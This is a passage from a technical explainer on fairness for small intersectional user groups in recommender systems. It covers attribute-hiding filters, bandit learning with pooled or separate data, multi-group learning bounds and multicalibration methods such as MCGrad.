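| 90% | 0.544 | 0.051 | 0.168 | 0.691 |
| None (DiffRec) | 0.549 | 0.052 | 0.171 | 0.693 |

With 90% removed, the gaps were almost as large as DiffRec's, so the fairness component had stopped working. NDCG fell by only 3% on films and 9% on music, so an engineer who monitored overall accuracy could easily miss the failure. Part of the increase in the gaps may be sampling noise, if the researchers also measured them on fewer people.

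After the 90% cut, about 170 women and 18 people with narrow interests remained in the data. Jiang and Fan call such sparsity "very rare", which is reasonable for two broad groups. But in the service with 9,000 groups, the average group has 111 users, so groups this small would be normal.

### Hiding attributes with one filter each

Another approach is to try to keep recommendations from depending on certain attributes. Bose and Hamilton (2019), in *Compositional Fairness Constraints for Graph Embeddings*, imagine a button that lets users tell a film service to ignore their gender. With ten attributes, users could choose from 1,023 combinations to hide, and training a separate model for each would be impractical.

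Their method instead trains one filter for each attribute, such as gender or age. Each filter is a small neural network that takes the list of numbers representing a user and returns a new list with less information about that attribute. If the user wants to hide both gender and age, the system averages the outputs of those two filters and makes recommendations from the result.

During training, other networks called discriminators learn to predict the hidden attributes from the averaged list. The filters learn to make these predictions fail while keeping the recommendations accurate. At each training step, the software includes each attribute with 50% probability, so the filters learn to work together in many combinations. Bose and Hamilton found that the filters could also hide combinations that had not come up in training. Their published code, *Flexible Fairness Constraints* (2019), sets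 ten sensitive attributes for data from the discussion site Reddit.

Each attribute needs one filter, so the service with 9,000 groups would need only four, for gender, age, region and language. Each filter could learn from all one million users, and even the rarest region, with 2,000 users, provides far more examples than most intersections.

However, hiding each attribute separately doesn't hide their combinations. For example, one number in a user's list could be 1 for younger women and older men, and 0 for older women and younger men. If the four groups are the same size, neither discriminator can use this number to predict gender or age better than chance. But the system could still use it to serve the two pairs of groups very differently. Bose and Hamilton acknowledge that their method doesn't necessarily produce fairness for subgroups. A discriminator for all 9,000 combinations could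 detect the problem in principle, but it would have only about 111 examples of each.

Hiding an attribute also doesn't make recommendations equally good. Suppose a service shows everyone the same ten popular songs, and 60% of men but only 20% of women like at least one of them. The list doesn't depend on gender, but it serves women much worse. Bose and Hamilton note that a solution like this satisfies their condition perfectly if the penalty for revealing attributes is strong enough, because a system that represents all users identically reveals nothing about them. With a weaker penalty, there is a trade-off between accuracy and hiding the attribute.

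Filters could make the service worse for a small group with unusual tastes. If age and country help the model guess what women over 50 in Peru like, removing that information leaves the model with only their listening history, which may be short. The filters also don't add data about the group or give its losses more weight.

Gaps between broad groups can still shrink. In Jiang and Fan's comparison on MovieLens, the filters had an error gap of 0.031 between men and women, compared with 0.079 for matrix factorisation. But the filters ran on a different, more accurate underlying model, so they may not explain the whole difference.

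## Learning separately for each intersection or sharing data

Worst-group training works with past data, but a live service can also learn by showing an item, recording the response, and using that response to choose items for later users. Each test of an unfamiliar item risks giving someone a bad recommendation, and a small group offers few chances to test. The engineer can either learn each intersection's tastes from its own members alone or let related groups share data. Sharing data during learning changes what people see, unlike pooling in an audit, which changes only the estimate of how well they are served.

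### The upper confidence bound rule

A common method for learning by trial is the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule. It gives every item an index and recommends the item with the highest one:

index = average score so far + V × √(2 ln t / N).

Here t is the number of rounds so far, N is how often the system has shown the item, and V is the highest possible score. The second term is an uncertainty bonus that shrinks as the system shows the item more often.

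Suppose scores run from 0 to 1. After 100 rounds, the system has shown song A 65 times, with an average score of 0.60, and song B 35 times, with an average of 0.50. A's index is 0.60 + 0.38 = 0.98 and B's is 0.50 + 0.51 = 1.01, so the system tries B again although its average is lower. If, after 10,000 rounds, the system has shown A 9,000 times and B 1,000 times and their averages haven't changed, A's index is 0.645 and B's is 0.636, so the system picks A.

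Researchers judge such methods by their regret, the total value lost compared with always giving each group its best fixed recommendation. The average loss per round shrinks towards zero if regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, but not if regret grows in proportion to that number, because the system then keeps making the same mistake.

### What a system loses by knowing nothing about the user

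Ling and Ziani apply the UCB rule to users who arrive one at a time and belong to several overlapping base groups, such as women, people over 50 and users in Peru. In each round, the system recommends K items and sees the user's scores for only those items. Average tastes stay the same over time.

The first result concerns a "group-blind" system, which chooses without any information about the current user. Two-thirds of users in the example belong to a majority and one-third to a minority. In the simplest version, the system recommends one of two items each round. One item is worth 1 to the majority and nothing to the minority, and the other has these values reversed. A system that knows each user's group can earn 1 per round. The best blind system always recommends the majority's item and earns 2/3 per round on average. It therefore loses 1/3 per round however long it runs, or about 67,000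 over 200,000 rounds. The minority bears the whole loss because its members never get the item they value.

Longer lists do not necessarily help. If the system recommends five of 15 items, and each group has five favourites that the other group doesn't want, the loss is 5/3 per round. More generally, a blind system keeps losing value whenever the best single list for the whole population is not the best list for some group.

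The result is mathematically sound, but few real recommenders are blind in this sense. Collaborative filtering uses each person's history, so it can recommend horror films to a woman who watches horror without data on her gender or age. The constant loss applies to a bestseller list shown to everyone, or to a first visit by someone the service has no data on. The result doesn't show that a personalised service must record demographic attributes.

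### Three ways to use group membership

Ling and Ziani compare three methods that see which groups the arriving user belongs to.

Intersection-Fitting runs a separate UCB learner for each intersection. When a woman over 50 in Peru arrives, the system uses only the scores from earlier women over 50 in Peru. With 9,000 intersections, it keeps 9,000 tables of averages and counts, all initially empty.

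Inner-Outer UCB keeps one table for each base group and one for all users. In the service with three genders, six age bands, 50 regions and ten languages, that makes 70 tables. For each arrival, it works like this:

1. Each of the user's groups proposes the K items with the highest indices in its own table.
2. The system averages the indices of each proposed list and follows the group with the highest average.
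3. It shows that group's whole list and adds the user's scores to that group's table only.

Group-Item UCB uses the same 70 tables but can mix items from different groups. It gives each item its highest index across the user's groups, then shows the K items with the highest values. It records each item's score in the table that supplied its index. With one recommendation per round, the two pooled methods are identical.

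Both methods allow other base groups. An engineer could compromise between 70 tables and 9,000, for example by giving women over 50 their own table, but Ling and Ziani did not test this.

### What the regret bounds guarantee

Separate learners have a guarantee. Suppose the catalogue has n items and the service runs for T rounds, in which an intersection can expect m arrivals. Ling and Ziani prove that its expected regret is at most

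V × [4√(2nK × m × ln(2T)) + 2nK].

With 15 items, one recommendation and 200,000 rounds, this bound is V × (78.7√m + 30). Regret cannot exceed V per arrival under any method, so the bound is useful only when it is below V × m, which takes about 6,250 arrivals, or 3.1% of all users. An intersection with 0.1% of users has 200 arrivals, so its bound is about 1,140 × V, although its regret cannot exceed 200 × V.

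For an average intersection in the service with 9,000 groups, the bound becomes useful after about 82 million arrivals in total, even with only 15 items. This number grows roughly in proportion to the number of items, so a job service with 20,000 titles would need over a thousand times as many arrivals.

Using a separate learner for each intersection makes the bound for a broad group √H times as large as it would be with one learner for the whole group, where H is the number of intersections in the group. Women in this service belong to 3,000 intersections, so their bound is about 55 times as large.

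These are upper limits, and actual regret may be much lower. Ling and Ziani also prove a lower limit: for any method, there is some pattern of tastes under which a group's regret is at least V × √m / 43.5. For 200 arrivals, that is only a third of V. The two limits are too far apart to show whether separate learning is slow in practice. But both grow with the square root of the group's arrivals, so halving the guaranteed loss per arrival takes about four times as many arrivals.

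### How sharing can go permanently wrong

The two pooled methods have no general guarantee. Inner-Outer UCB adapts a technique from *Oracle Efficient Algorithms for Groupwise Regret* (2023), whose guarantee requires observing an outcome that shows how well each group's learner would have done. A recommender receives feedback only on the list it showed, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

Ling and Ziani construct a case in which the pooled methods never recover. There are two items, x and y, and two base groups, A and B:

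| Users | Share of arrivals | Value of x | Value of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in A | 80% | 1 | 0 |
| In both A and B | 10% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Only in B | 10% | 0 | 0.6 |

Users in both groups should get y, because x is worthless to them. But on average, at least eight of every nine recommendations of x through A's table go to people who are only in A and love it, so the table's average for x settles at 8/9 or higher. No table's average for y can exceed 0.6. As a result, x looks better for users in both groups, and in the long run the system almost always shows it to them.

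Group B as a whole could earn 0.11 per round if it always got y, but it earns at most 0.06. More arrivals don't correct this error, a form of fairness gerrymandering, because the extra data has the same mixture of users. A separate learner for the intersection would soon detect that its members prefer y.

### Two simulations with opposite results

The first experiment uses eight book clubs on Goodreads. The club memberships are real, but Ling and Ziani simulated the tastes because they had too few ratings for each combination of clubs. They gave each club a strong preference for one genre and set the taste of each intersection to the average of its clubs' tastes.

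The second uses nine themes from BoardGameGeek, a site where people rate board games. A user belongs to a theme if they have rated at least five games with that theme and those games make up at least 20% of their ratings. Here each intersection's true taste is taken to be its average real rating, with no rule connecting it to the tastes of the base groups.

Both simulations mainly use 15 items. The table shows average regret per intersection at the end, so lower is better:

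| Data and list length | Group-blind | Separate learners | Inner-Outer | Group-Item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodreads, 1 item | 728 | 514 | 44 | 44 |
| Goodreads, 3 items | 1,970 | 813 | 516 | 54 |
| Goodreads, 5 items | 2,250 | 615 | 1,097 | 13 |
| BoardGameGeek, 1 item | 89,014 | 36,948 | 61,128 | 61,128 |
| BoardGameGeek, 3 items | 155,000 | 37,109 | 76,915 | 74,694 |
| BoardGameGeek, 5 items | 212,756 | 33,921 | 79,981 | 74,248 |

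On Goodreads, with one book recommended at a time, separate learning removed only 29% of the blind system's regret within 200,000 rounds, while pooling removed 94%. Group-Item UCB's regret stayed close to zero at every list length. With lists of five, Inner-Outer UCB did worse than separate learning, probably because it must take the whole list from one club. Someone in both a mystery club and a history club would be better served by some books from each. With 72 books instead of 15, separate learners had more books to test, and Inner-Outer UCB beat them again, with a regret of 621 compared with 2,742.

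On BoardGameGeek, separate learning had at most about half the regret of the pooled methods. With 72 games and one recommendation, pooling had slightly more regret than ignoring the groups (317,283 compared with 306,411). Five repeated runs gave similar results, so chance in the simulated arrivals and scores does not explain the difference.

Ling and Ziani suggest that pooling works when intersections inherit their groups' tastes and fails when they don't. This is plausible and fits their constructed case, but the experiments also differ in length: Goodreads ran for 200,000 rounds and BoardGameGeek for 2 to 10 million. Separate learners make most of their mistakes early, while a biased pooled average keeps causing losses, so a longer run favours separate learning regardless of tastes.

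The BoardGameGeek design probably also exaggerates how much tastes differ. If an intersection has a single rating for a game, the simulation treats that rating as the group's true average, so sampling noise looks like a difference in taste. The researchers also removed games popular across themes because they wanted a catalogue that rewards personalisation. The averaging rule in the Goodreads simulation has the opposite effect, making tastes look more alike. Each simulation is best read as a favourable case for one of the two approaches, and they don't show which case is more common.

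Both experiments are also small, with eight or nine base groups that make at most 256 or 512 intersections. None of the groups is demographic. Within an intersection, simulated users differ only by random noise, so the experiments can't show how much either approach would add to a recommender that already uses individual histories. On a real service, even a perfect learner for women over 50 in Peru would give them all the same list despite their differences.

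### How similar groups need to be

*Multitask Bandit Learning Through Heterogeneous Feedback Aggregation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows more precisely when sharing data helps. In its model, several learners, each of which could be a group of users, choose from the same items. An item's average score differs by at most ε between any two learners.

If ε is known, their method estimates each item's score from a mixture of the group's own data and other groups' data. Other groups' data reduces the noise but may introduce an error of up to ε, so the method chooses the mixture with the smallest total error. It gives other groups' data more weight when a group has little of its own.

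Suppose ε is 0.02. If an item is more than 0.10 worse than the best item for one group, it must be more than 0.06 worse for every group, because each item's average can differ by at most 0.02 between groups. The groups can then pool their data to rule it out instead of each testing it alone. When all the poor items are this clearly bad, sharing data among M groups can cut the bound on the groups' combined regret by a factor of nearly M.

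Sharing barely helps, however, when two items differ by only 0.005 in every group, even if the groups' tastes are identical. A reliable method has to allow for differences of up to 0.02 between groups, which could lead one group to prefer the other item. Each group must therefore test both items about as often as it would alone. This makes sharing good for eliminating recommendations that hardly anyone wants, but much less useful for finding a small group's favourite among several good items.

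This method never does worse than separate learning by more than a constant factor if ε really is an upper limit, but a service rarely knows ε in advance. Wang and colleagues prove that a method that guards against every possible difference between groups must give up most of the benefit of sharing in many cases where the groups are similar. The lack of a guarantee for fast pooled methods may therefore be partly unavoidable. An important limitation is that in Wang and colleagues' model, every group makes a choice in every round, so no group is rare.

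As a compromise, Ling and Ziani propose that future work start each intersection with its base groups' data, then switch to its own data once it has enough arrivals. This would limit permanent errors like the one in their constructed case. But an intersection with 200 arrivals might never have enough to switch, in which case its members would depend on the pooled data throughout.

### Guarantees for thousands of overlapping groups

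A related theory covers training on a fixed set of past examples. *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability* (Rothblum and Yona, 2021) defines the goal of multi-group learning as finding a single predictor whose average loss on every group is close to that of the best candidate model for that group. The engineer specifies the candidate models and the groups, which may overlap. The best candidates for different groups may conflict, so the final predictor usually combines several.

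The theory mostly concerns classification, but it could apply to a recommender with a loss such as 1 − NDCG, because that loss lies between 0 and 1 and a group's loss is the average over its members.

Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, give a method that works with any finite collection of groups:

1. Pair every group with every candidate model. A pair is "awake" when the current example belongs to its group and "asleep" otherwise.
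2. Go through the examples one by one, predicting each with a weighted mixture of the awake pairs.
3. Once the correct answer is known, adjust the weights of the awake pairs according to how well they did.
4. For a new user, choose one of the weightings from this process at random, and use it to pick a model from the pairs that are awake.

With high probability, the following holds for all groups at once:

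loss on the group ≤ loss of its best candidate + C × √(ln(G × M) / n).

G is the number of groups, M the number of candidate models, n the number of examples from the group, and C a constant. (A smaller term, proportional to 1/n, is left out.)

Almost all the difficulty of satisfying thousands of groups at once comes from their small size, because the number of groups enters the error term only inside a logarithm. With 1,000 candidate models and a million users who contribute one example each, going from ten equal groups to 9,000 raises ln(G × M) from 9.2 to 16.0, which increases the error term by 32%. The same change cuts the examples per group from 100,000 to 111, which increases the error term 30-fold.

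With the constants that Tosh and Hsu prove, a group needs about 142,000 examples before the error term falls below 1, the largest possible loss. These constants are probably far too pessimistic, so the figure doesn't show how much data a real system needs, but it does mean the theorem guarantees nothing for a group of 111.

Ignoring constants and the logarithm of G, the bound on a group's error is what you would expect from choosing a model using that group's examples alone. Multi-group learning thus avoids sacrificing one overlapping group to another, but it doesn't guarantee that a small group will benefit from data from neighbouring groups. The guarantee for women as a whole also doesn't protect a group too small to affect that average much.

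Tosh and Hsu also offer a simpler method that produces a readable list of rules. It starts with the best single model for all users, searches for a group that another candidate model would serve clearly better, and puts a rule for that group at the top of the list. It repeats this until it finds no large improvement. An engineer can see which groups have their own rules, but the bound on the error falls more slowly as data accumulates and depends on the size of the smallest group covered.

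### Separate training costs broad groups more

*A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (Sun, Chzhen and colleagues, 2026) shows why training a separate model for each exact intersection can waste data. In its example, there are as many groups as intersections, and each group contains every intersection except one. One of two possible answers is slightly better for everybody. Each separate model has to learn which one from its own intersection's examples, and when there are few, it often picks the wrong answer.

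The error for each group then grows with √G, whereas the error of the method that shares data grows only with √(ln G). For 9,000 groups, these factors are about 95 and 3. The researchers also prove that no method can avoid the smaller factor in general. The larger factor resembles the √H in Ling and Ziani's bound for broad groups, and the example shows that in classification such a penalty can be real rather than just an artefact of a loose proof. But every group in the example contains at least half of all users, so it doesn't show that sharing data helps with tiny intersections.

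Sun and colleagues identify a condition under which error can fall much faster, in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. One version requires the group's best model to beat every other candidate by a clear margin in each intersection within the group, not just on average over the whole group. Consistent with this, pooled learning was fast on Goodreads and BoardGameGeek when the intersections within a group largely agreed.

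The same faster rate is possible if each group has a candidate that makes no mistakes on it, the case studied in *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (2026). This is unrealistic for recommendation because people's choices are never perfectly predictable.

*Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) further reduces the extra data that having many groups requires. With four attributes, each user belongs to only 2⁴ = 16 of the 15,708 broad and narrow groups, counting the group of all users. The amount of data required then depends on the logarithm of 16 (2.8) instead of the logarithm of 15,708 (9.7), and on how complex the candidate models are.

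However, the total data required is still inversely proportional to the share of the smallest group covered. Adding a fifth attribute with two equally common values raises the logarithm of the number of groups only from 2.8 to 3.5, but it halves the share of the narrowest groups, which doubles the data needed. Research on classification has therefore largely solved the problem of having many groups, but covering small groups still requires a lot of data.

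The strength of the guarantee also depends on the candidate models. Rothblum and Yona point out that it is weak if no candidate works well for a group, and that a company could deliberately choose such a set. If every candidate does badly for women over 50 in Peru, the final predictor can match the best of them and still do badly.

### When the system sees only the responses to its own lists

In classification, each example shows how well every candidate would have done, but on a live recommender, a user who saw one song provides no direct evidence about the other 14 songs. This missing evidence makes the guarantees for small groups much weaker.

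*Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts* (2019) covers the easier case, in which users arrive over time and the system learns afterwards how every option would have performed. Regret on a group with m arrivals is then about √(m × ln N), where N is the number of options across all groups. With 15 items in each of 70 groups, N is 1,050. Ignoring constants, a group with 200 arrivals would have a regret of at most about 37, or 0.19 per arrival.

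*Near-optimal Per-Action Regret Bounds for Sleeping Bandits* (Nguyen and Mehta, 2024) studies the harder case, in which the system sees only the result of the option it chose. Its bound for this kind of problem depends on the total number of rounds, not just the group's own. The bound is about √(T × n × ln N), or 4,600 for 200,000 rounds and 15 items. A group with 200 arrivals can't lose more than 200, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for that group.

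They also prove that this weakness is partly unavoidable. Any method with the best possible guarantee over all rounds will, in at least one case, keep losing a constant amount on some option's rare appearances. The proof assumes that an adversary makes learning as hard as possible by choosing both who arrives and what they like, which is a harsher setting than real users create. The result doesn't apply to separate learners, because their guarantee assumes that average tastes never change. But an intersection with a few arrivals a month may need years to collect enough data, and its tastes could well change in that time.

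## Calibrating predictions across very many groups

Many recommenders predict the probability that a user will click on an item. A service can use this probability to decide whether to send a notification or which advert to show, so it needs to be accurate as well as rank items in a good order. Predictions are calibrated if they match how often users actually click. When a system predicts a 5% click rate for a large set of items, users should click on about 5% of them.

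Calibration over all users can hide errors in small groups. Suppose a music service predicts a 5% chance of a click for each of a million pairs of users and songs, and users click on 50,000 of them. The predictions match the overall click rate, but they are too high for women over 50 in Peru, who account for 20,000 of the pairs and click on only 2% of them. Everyone else clicks on about 5.06%, which brings the overall rate to 5% and hides the error.

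*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration. It requires predictions to be calibrated within every group of a large family, and the groups can overlap.

### The formal definition

Let x_i be the predicted probability of a click for pair i, and p_i the true probability. For a group S and a prediction v, let S_v be all the pairs in S with a prediction of v. The predictions are α-calibrated on S if, after setting aside at most a share α of the group,

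|v − average of p_i over S_v| ≤ α, for every v.

Predictions are α-multicalibrated on a family of groups if they are α-calibrated on every group in the family. Nobody can observe the true probabilities, so engineers compare predictions with the share of user-item pairs that led to a click.

The definition checks each level of prediction because a group's average prediction can be correct even when the individual predictions are wrong. If every member of a group has a 50% chance of clicking, a system could predict 100% for half of them and 0% for the rest. The average would be right, but every prediction would be off by 50 percentage points.

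The family must also include narrow groups. Suppose half of a group always clicks and the other half never does. A prediction of 50% for everyone is calibrated for the group as a whole, and the error appears only if the family includes the two halves. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues suggest families such as all groups defined by combinations of four attributes.

### Finding errors and correcting them

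Their algorithm can start from an existing model's predictions or from 50% for everyone. It divides the scale from 0 to 1 into narrow score ranges and then works like this:

1. Take one group and one score range, such as women over 50 in Peru with predicted click rates between 4.5% and 5.5%. Skip the combination if it contains too few pairs.
2. Compare the average prediction with the observed click rate.
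3. If they differ by more than the tolerance, shift all these predictions by the difference. In the example, they fall from 5% to 2%.
4. Go through all the other groups and score ranges in the same way.
5. Repeat the whole process until no combination needs a correction, then replace the predictions in each score range with their average.

One pass is not enough because corrections affect each other. After the Peruvian women's predictions fall to 2%, the remaining 5% predictions are slightly too low. The corrected pairs also join others that already had a prediction of 2%, which may make that score range miscalibrated for women or for people over 50.

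The process must end because every correction reduces the total squared error, which cannot fall below zero. For example, moving 20,000 predictions from 5% to their true average of 2% reduces it by 20,000 × 0.03² = 18. Because corrections make the predictions more accurate, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues see little conflict between multicalibration and accuracy, unlike with many other fairness requirements.

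The algorithm is slow when there are many groups because it checks each one separately, so doubling the number of groups doubles the work. Most click rates are low, so the score ranges must be narrow enough to tell 2% from 3%, which adds to the work. With ranges 0.1 percentage points wide, 9,000 groups have up to nine million combinations of group and score range to check in each pass. A faster search is possible for some families of groups, but in general it faces the same computational barrier as the search for badly served groups that Kearns and colleagues studied.

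Making predictions also takes longer. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes a practical version that stores its corrections in a list and applies them one at a time to every new prediction.

The amount of data needed depends mostly on the size of the smallest group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' bound on the number of examples grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, as in multi-group learning, but it grows about 32-fold if the smallest group's share shrinks tenfold.

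### How small groups escape the requirement

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues measure each group's error relative to its size, so a 0.1-point limit is equally strict for large and small groups. They exclude groups below a minimum share of the population because there would not be enough data to guarantee this limit for all of them.

Many later papers multiply the error by the group's share of the population instead. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) uses such a measure. Himmelreich and colleagues' objection to weighted gaps applies here too. With a limit of 0.001, the system could predict a 100% click rate for a group that makes up 0.1% of the population and never clicks, and still meet the requirement.

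Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGRAD*, a paper from Meta, use a limit that depends on how much a group's results vary by chance. If every pair in a group has the same predicted click rate p, their condition is

share × error ≤ α × √(share × p × (1 − p)).

Dividing both sides by the share limits the error to α × √(p(1 − p)/share). This limit still grows as groups get smaller, but only in proportion to 1/√share. The next table compares the three definitions for a predicted click rate of 2%, with α set so that each definition allows an error of 0.1 percentage points for the whole population.

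| Group share | Original definition | Weighted by share | Scaled by chance variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1 points | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| 10% | 0.1 points | 1 point | 0.3 points |
| 1% | 0.1 points | 10 points | 1 point |
| 0.1% | 0.1 points | no limit | 3.2 points |
| 0.01% | 0.1 points | no limit | 10 points |

The scaled definition is a clear improvement for small groups but still loose. A group with a share of 0.1% and a predicted click rate of 2% could have a true rate anywhere from zero to 5.2%.

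The scaling comes from a measure that Guy, Haimovich and colleagues developed at Meta (*Measuring multi-calibration*, 2025). For each group, it finds the range of scores with the largest total gap between predictions and outcomes, then divides that gap by the group's standard error. The multicalibration error is the highest result across all groups. Guy and colleagues found that the measure was mostly noise without this division, and they suggest leaving out groups with fewer than about ten members.

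The multicalibration error therefore measures the strength of the evidence for a problem, not the harm it does. Suppose each of a million users has seen 20 recommendations. A group of 111 users then has 2,220 pairs, and at a click rate of 2% its standard error is 0.3 percentage points. Even if all 9,000 groups were perfectly calibrated, the highest result would typically be about four standard errors. If the system predicted 2% for this group and the true rate were 3%, the prediction would be a third too low, but the error would not stand out. The calculation is also optimistic because it treats each user's 20 responses as independent.

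### MCGrad: repeated corrections without a list of groups

Tax and colleagues' method, MCGrad, takes the attributes as input and needs no list of groups. It uses gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts pairs by a series of yes-or-no conditions, such as "over 50" or "in Peru", and gives the same correction to all pairs that reach the same final branch, called a leaf. Boosting adds many small trees one after another, each correcting errors that the earlier ones left.

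MCGrad's main idea is to give the trees the current prediction as an extra attribute. A leaf can then contain women over 50 in Peru whose predicted click rate is above 4.5%, which is close to the combination of group and score range that the original algorithm would check. The trees look for the combinations that matter most, so nobody has to list them. The method has four steps:

1. Set aside part of the data for validation.
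2. Train a set of boosted trees on the attributes and the current predictions, and add their corrections.
3. Multiply the result by a constant, usually close to 1, because boosting deliberately makes its corrections a little too small.
4. Repeat with the new predictions, and stop when another round would increase the loss on the validation data.

If even the first round doesn't help, MCGrad keeps the original model. Multiple rounds matter because correcting some predictions can create new errors elsewhere. Limiting MCGrad to one round more than doubled its multicalibration error on six of 11 data sets, and some of the largest data sets needed 20 to 35 rounds.

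Tax and colleagues compared it with the original algorithm and two other methods. Isotonic regression adjusts the scale of everyone's predictions in the same way, without changing their order. Discretization-Free MultiCalibration (DFMC) trains one set of shallow boosted trees and needs a list of groups. The table shows the average reduction in multicalibration error on the 11 public data sets and the time per prediction with 1,000 groups.

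| Method | Reduction, wide range of groups | Reduction, short list of groups | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56.1% | 54% | about 20 microseconds |
| DFMC | 11.9% | 51% | 1,292 microseconds |
| Isotonic regression | 9.6% | 16% | not reported |
| Original algorithm | 1.4% | 36% | 5,019 microseconds |

The speed difference would be decisive for a live service. Correcting predictions for 1,000 candidate songs one at a time would add 0.02 seconds to each request with MCGrad, 1.3 seconds with DFMC and five seconds with the original algorithm.

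The accuracy comparison is less one-sided than 56.1% against 11.9% suggests. The researchers gave DFMC and the original algorithm a list of fewer than 15 groups per data set, then tested all the methods on a much wider range of automatically generated groups. On the listed groups, DFMC did almost as well as MCGrad. The detailed results include a version of MCGrad restricted to group features, and its average reduction on the wider range of groups works out at only about 14%. Most of MCGrad's advantage therefore seems to come from using all the available attributes. That advantage still matters, because an engineer with thousands of intersections is unlikely to list the right ones.

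The starting model was also a simple logistic regression, which cannot learn on its own that an attribute matters differently in different groups. Boosted trees can, so some of the improvement may come from replacing a weak model with a better one. The 11 data sets cover topics such as income, employment, health insurance, mortgages and bank marketing, and none is about recommendation.

### What the theory guarantees

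In *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting*, Haimovich, Linder and colleagues (2026) proved that this kind of boosting reduces multicalibration error on the training data towards zero, given enough rounds. Their bound on the smallest error reached within T rounds is proportional to 1/√T. They also confirmed in experiments that the method must stop early to work well on new data.

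Earlier guarantees for this approach relied on extra assumptions, used a non-standard definition or held only on average over groups, as Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026) note in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*. They prove a guarantee for the worst group if the trees can correct any combination of group and score range and the engineer rounds the final predictions.

An extreme example shows why predictions need to be rounded. Suppose a system predicts a 50.0001% chance of a click for everyone who will click and 49.9999% for everyone who won't. The two predictions are practically the same, but each is wrong by about 50 points. If both are rounded to 50% and half of the users click, the predictions are calibrated.

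The new guarantee still gives little protection to small intersections, because its definition of error weights each group by its share.

### Small intersections and results from production

MCGrad's default settings require at least 160 examples in a leaf. In a recommender, an example would be one user's response to one item, so a group of 111 users could easily have enough. But another default, intended to prevent overfitting, requires the sum of p × (1 − p) over the examples in a leaf to be at least 20, where p is the predicted probability. At a predicted click rate of 2%, this takes about 1,020 examples. If each user has seen 20 items, a group with fewer than 51 users can't have its own leaf, and a group of 111 has enough data for at most two leaves.

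Smaller intersections share their leaves with other users. Women over 50 in Peru might get one correction as part of a leaf for older women and another as part of a leaf for Peru. This is a form of pooling, so it can miss or worsen an error that affects only the intersection. The validation check does not remove this risk, because it measures the average loss over everyone.

Meta has used MCGrad on hundreds of models. Live tests covered 27 models that already used Platt scaling, a simpler calibration method that adjusts all predictions with one curve. The MCGrad version did significantly better for 24 of them. The models were already boosted trees, so the improvement did not come from replacing a logistic regression. In a comparison on 120 other models, MCGrad reduced overall calibration error for 86%.

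These results are strong evidence that the method is practical and often improves predictions overall. They don't directly measure fairness, because every production result is for a model's whole population. Meta could have improved calibration for large groups in all 24 cases without improving it for any small intersectional group. The paper also does not identify which of the models recommend items.

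### When extra correction is unnecessary

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, found that many models need no special correction. They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times on five tabular data sets, including census, credit and medical data. Models that were already well calibrated overall, such as simple neural networks and random forests, were usually well calibrated within groups too.

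On the medical data, for example, the worst group's calibration error for a neural network was 0.086 with ordinary training and 0.076 with the better of two multicalibration algorithms, a difference within the margin of error. For naive Bayes, a simpler method with poor calibration, multicalibration reduced the error from 0.287 to 0.104. But isotonic regression, which doesn't use group information and needs no tuning, reduced it to 0.122.

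If predictions for a group are wrong in some score range, correcting them lowers the training loss, so a flexible model that minimises the loss should already have made most of the worthwhile corrections. This argument is much weaker for small groups, because their errors barely affect the average loss.

Hansen and colleagues used only 10 to 20 groups per data set, so their reassuring results apply to broad groups and a few intersections, not to thousands. Tax and colleagues tested many more groups and reached a different conclusion about isotonic regression, which rarely performed nearly as well as MCGrad. The two studies also used different starting models, so the number of groups may not explain the whole difference.

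Multicalibration helped larger models more. On image and language data, it often cut the worst group's error substantially, in one case from 0.07 to 0.02. It can also reduce accuracy, because the algorithms need data that the main model has not trained on. On mortgage data, holding back enough examples to get the best group calibration lowered a neural network's accuracy by about two percentage points.

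Many recommenders are trained only to rank relevant items above irrelevant ones, so their scores are not probabilities and Hansen and colleagues' reassuring result does not apply to them. *MLPlatt* (2026) describes a way to convert such scores into click probabilities without changing the order of the items. This makes the scores more useful for other decisions, but each user still sees the same list as before.

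### Why calibrated predictions can produce useless lists

Suppose women over 50 in Peru have an 11% chance of clicking on each of ten songs and a 1% chance of clicking on each of 90 others. Their average click rate across the 100 songs is 2%. A system that predicts 2% for every song is perfectly calibrated for this group, but its predictions can't be used to rank the songs. A random list of ten would get 0.2 clicks on average, while the best list would get 1.1.

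The system could distinguish good songs from bad ones for everyone else. Both sets of predictions would be calibrated, yet one group would get almost random recommendations. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues noted this weakness in ordinary calibration, since predicting the group's average for every member is perfectly calibrated but hurts the members who deserve a higher prediction.

Correcting a calibration error may not improve anyone's list. A recommender usually ranks items separately for each user, so halving all of one user's predictions leaves the order the same. A correction that depends only on gender, age and country therefore cannot change a user's ordinary ranked list. It matters when the service compares predictions across users or with a fixed threshold, such as the minimum predicted click rate for sending a notification.

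Multicalibration can improve rankings if the family also includes groups of items. If the ten good songs are all cumbia, a family that includes "women over 50 in Peru, cumbia" would expose the error, because the system predicts 2% for these pairs and the true rate is 11%. But data becomes scarce again, because each of the 54,000 combinations of user group and genre must have enough pairs in each score range. If the good songs share no feature that the system records, no such group can help.

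*Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (2023) studies how rankings of people can be unfair even when probabilities are calibrated within each group, because predictions may be more uncertain for some groups than for others. If a model has little information about one group of job applicants, it may give them all similar, middling scores, and the best of them rank below applicants whose qualifications it can estimate more precisely. The paper considers only one protected attribute at a time and leaves intersections to later work.

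### Calibration can fail before the user sees the list

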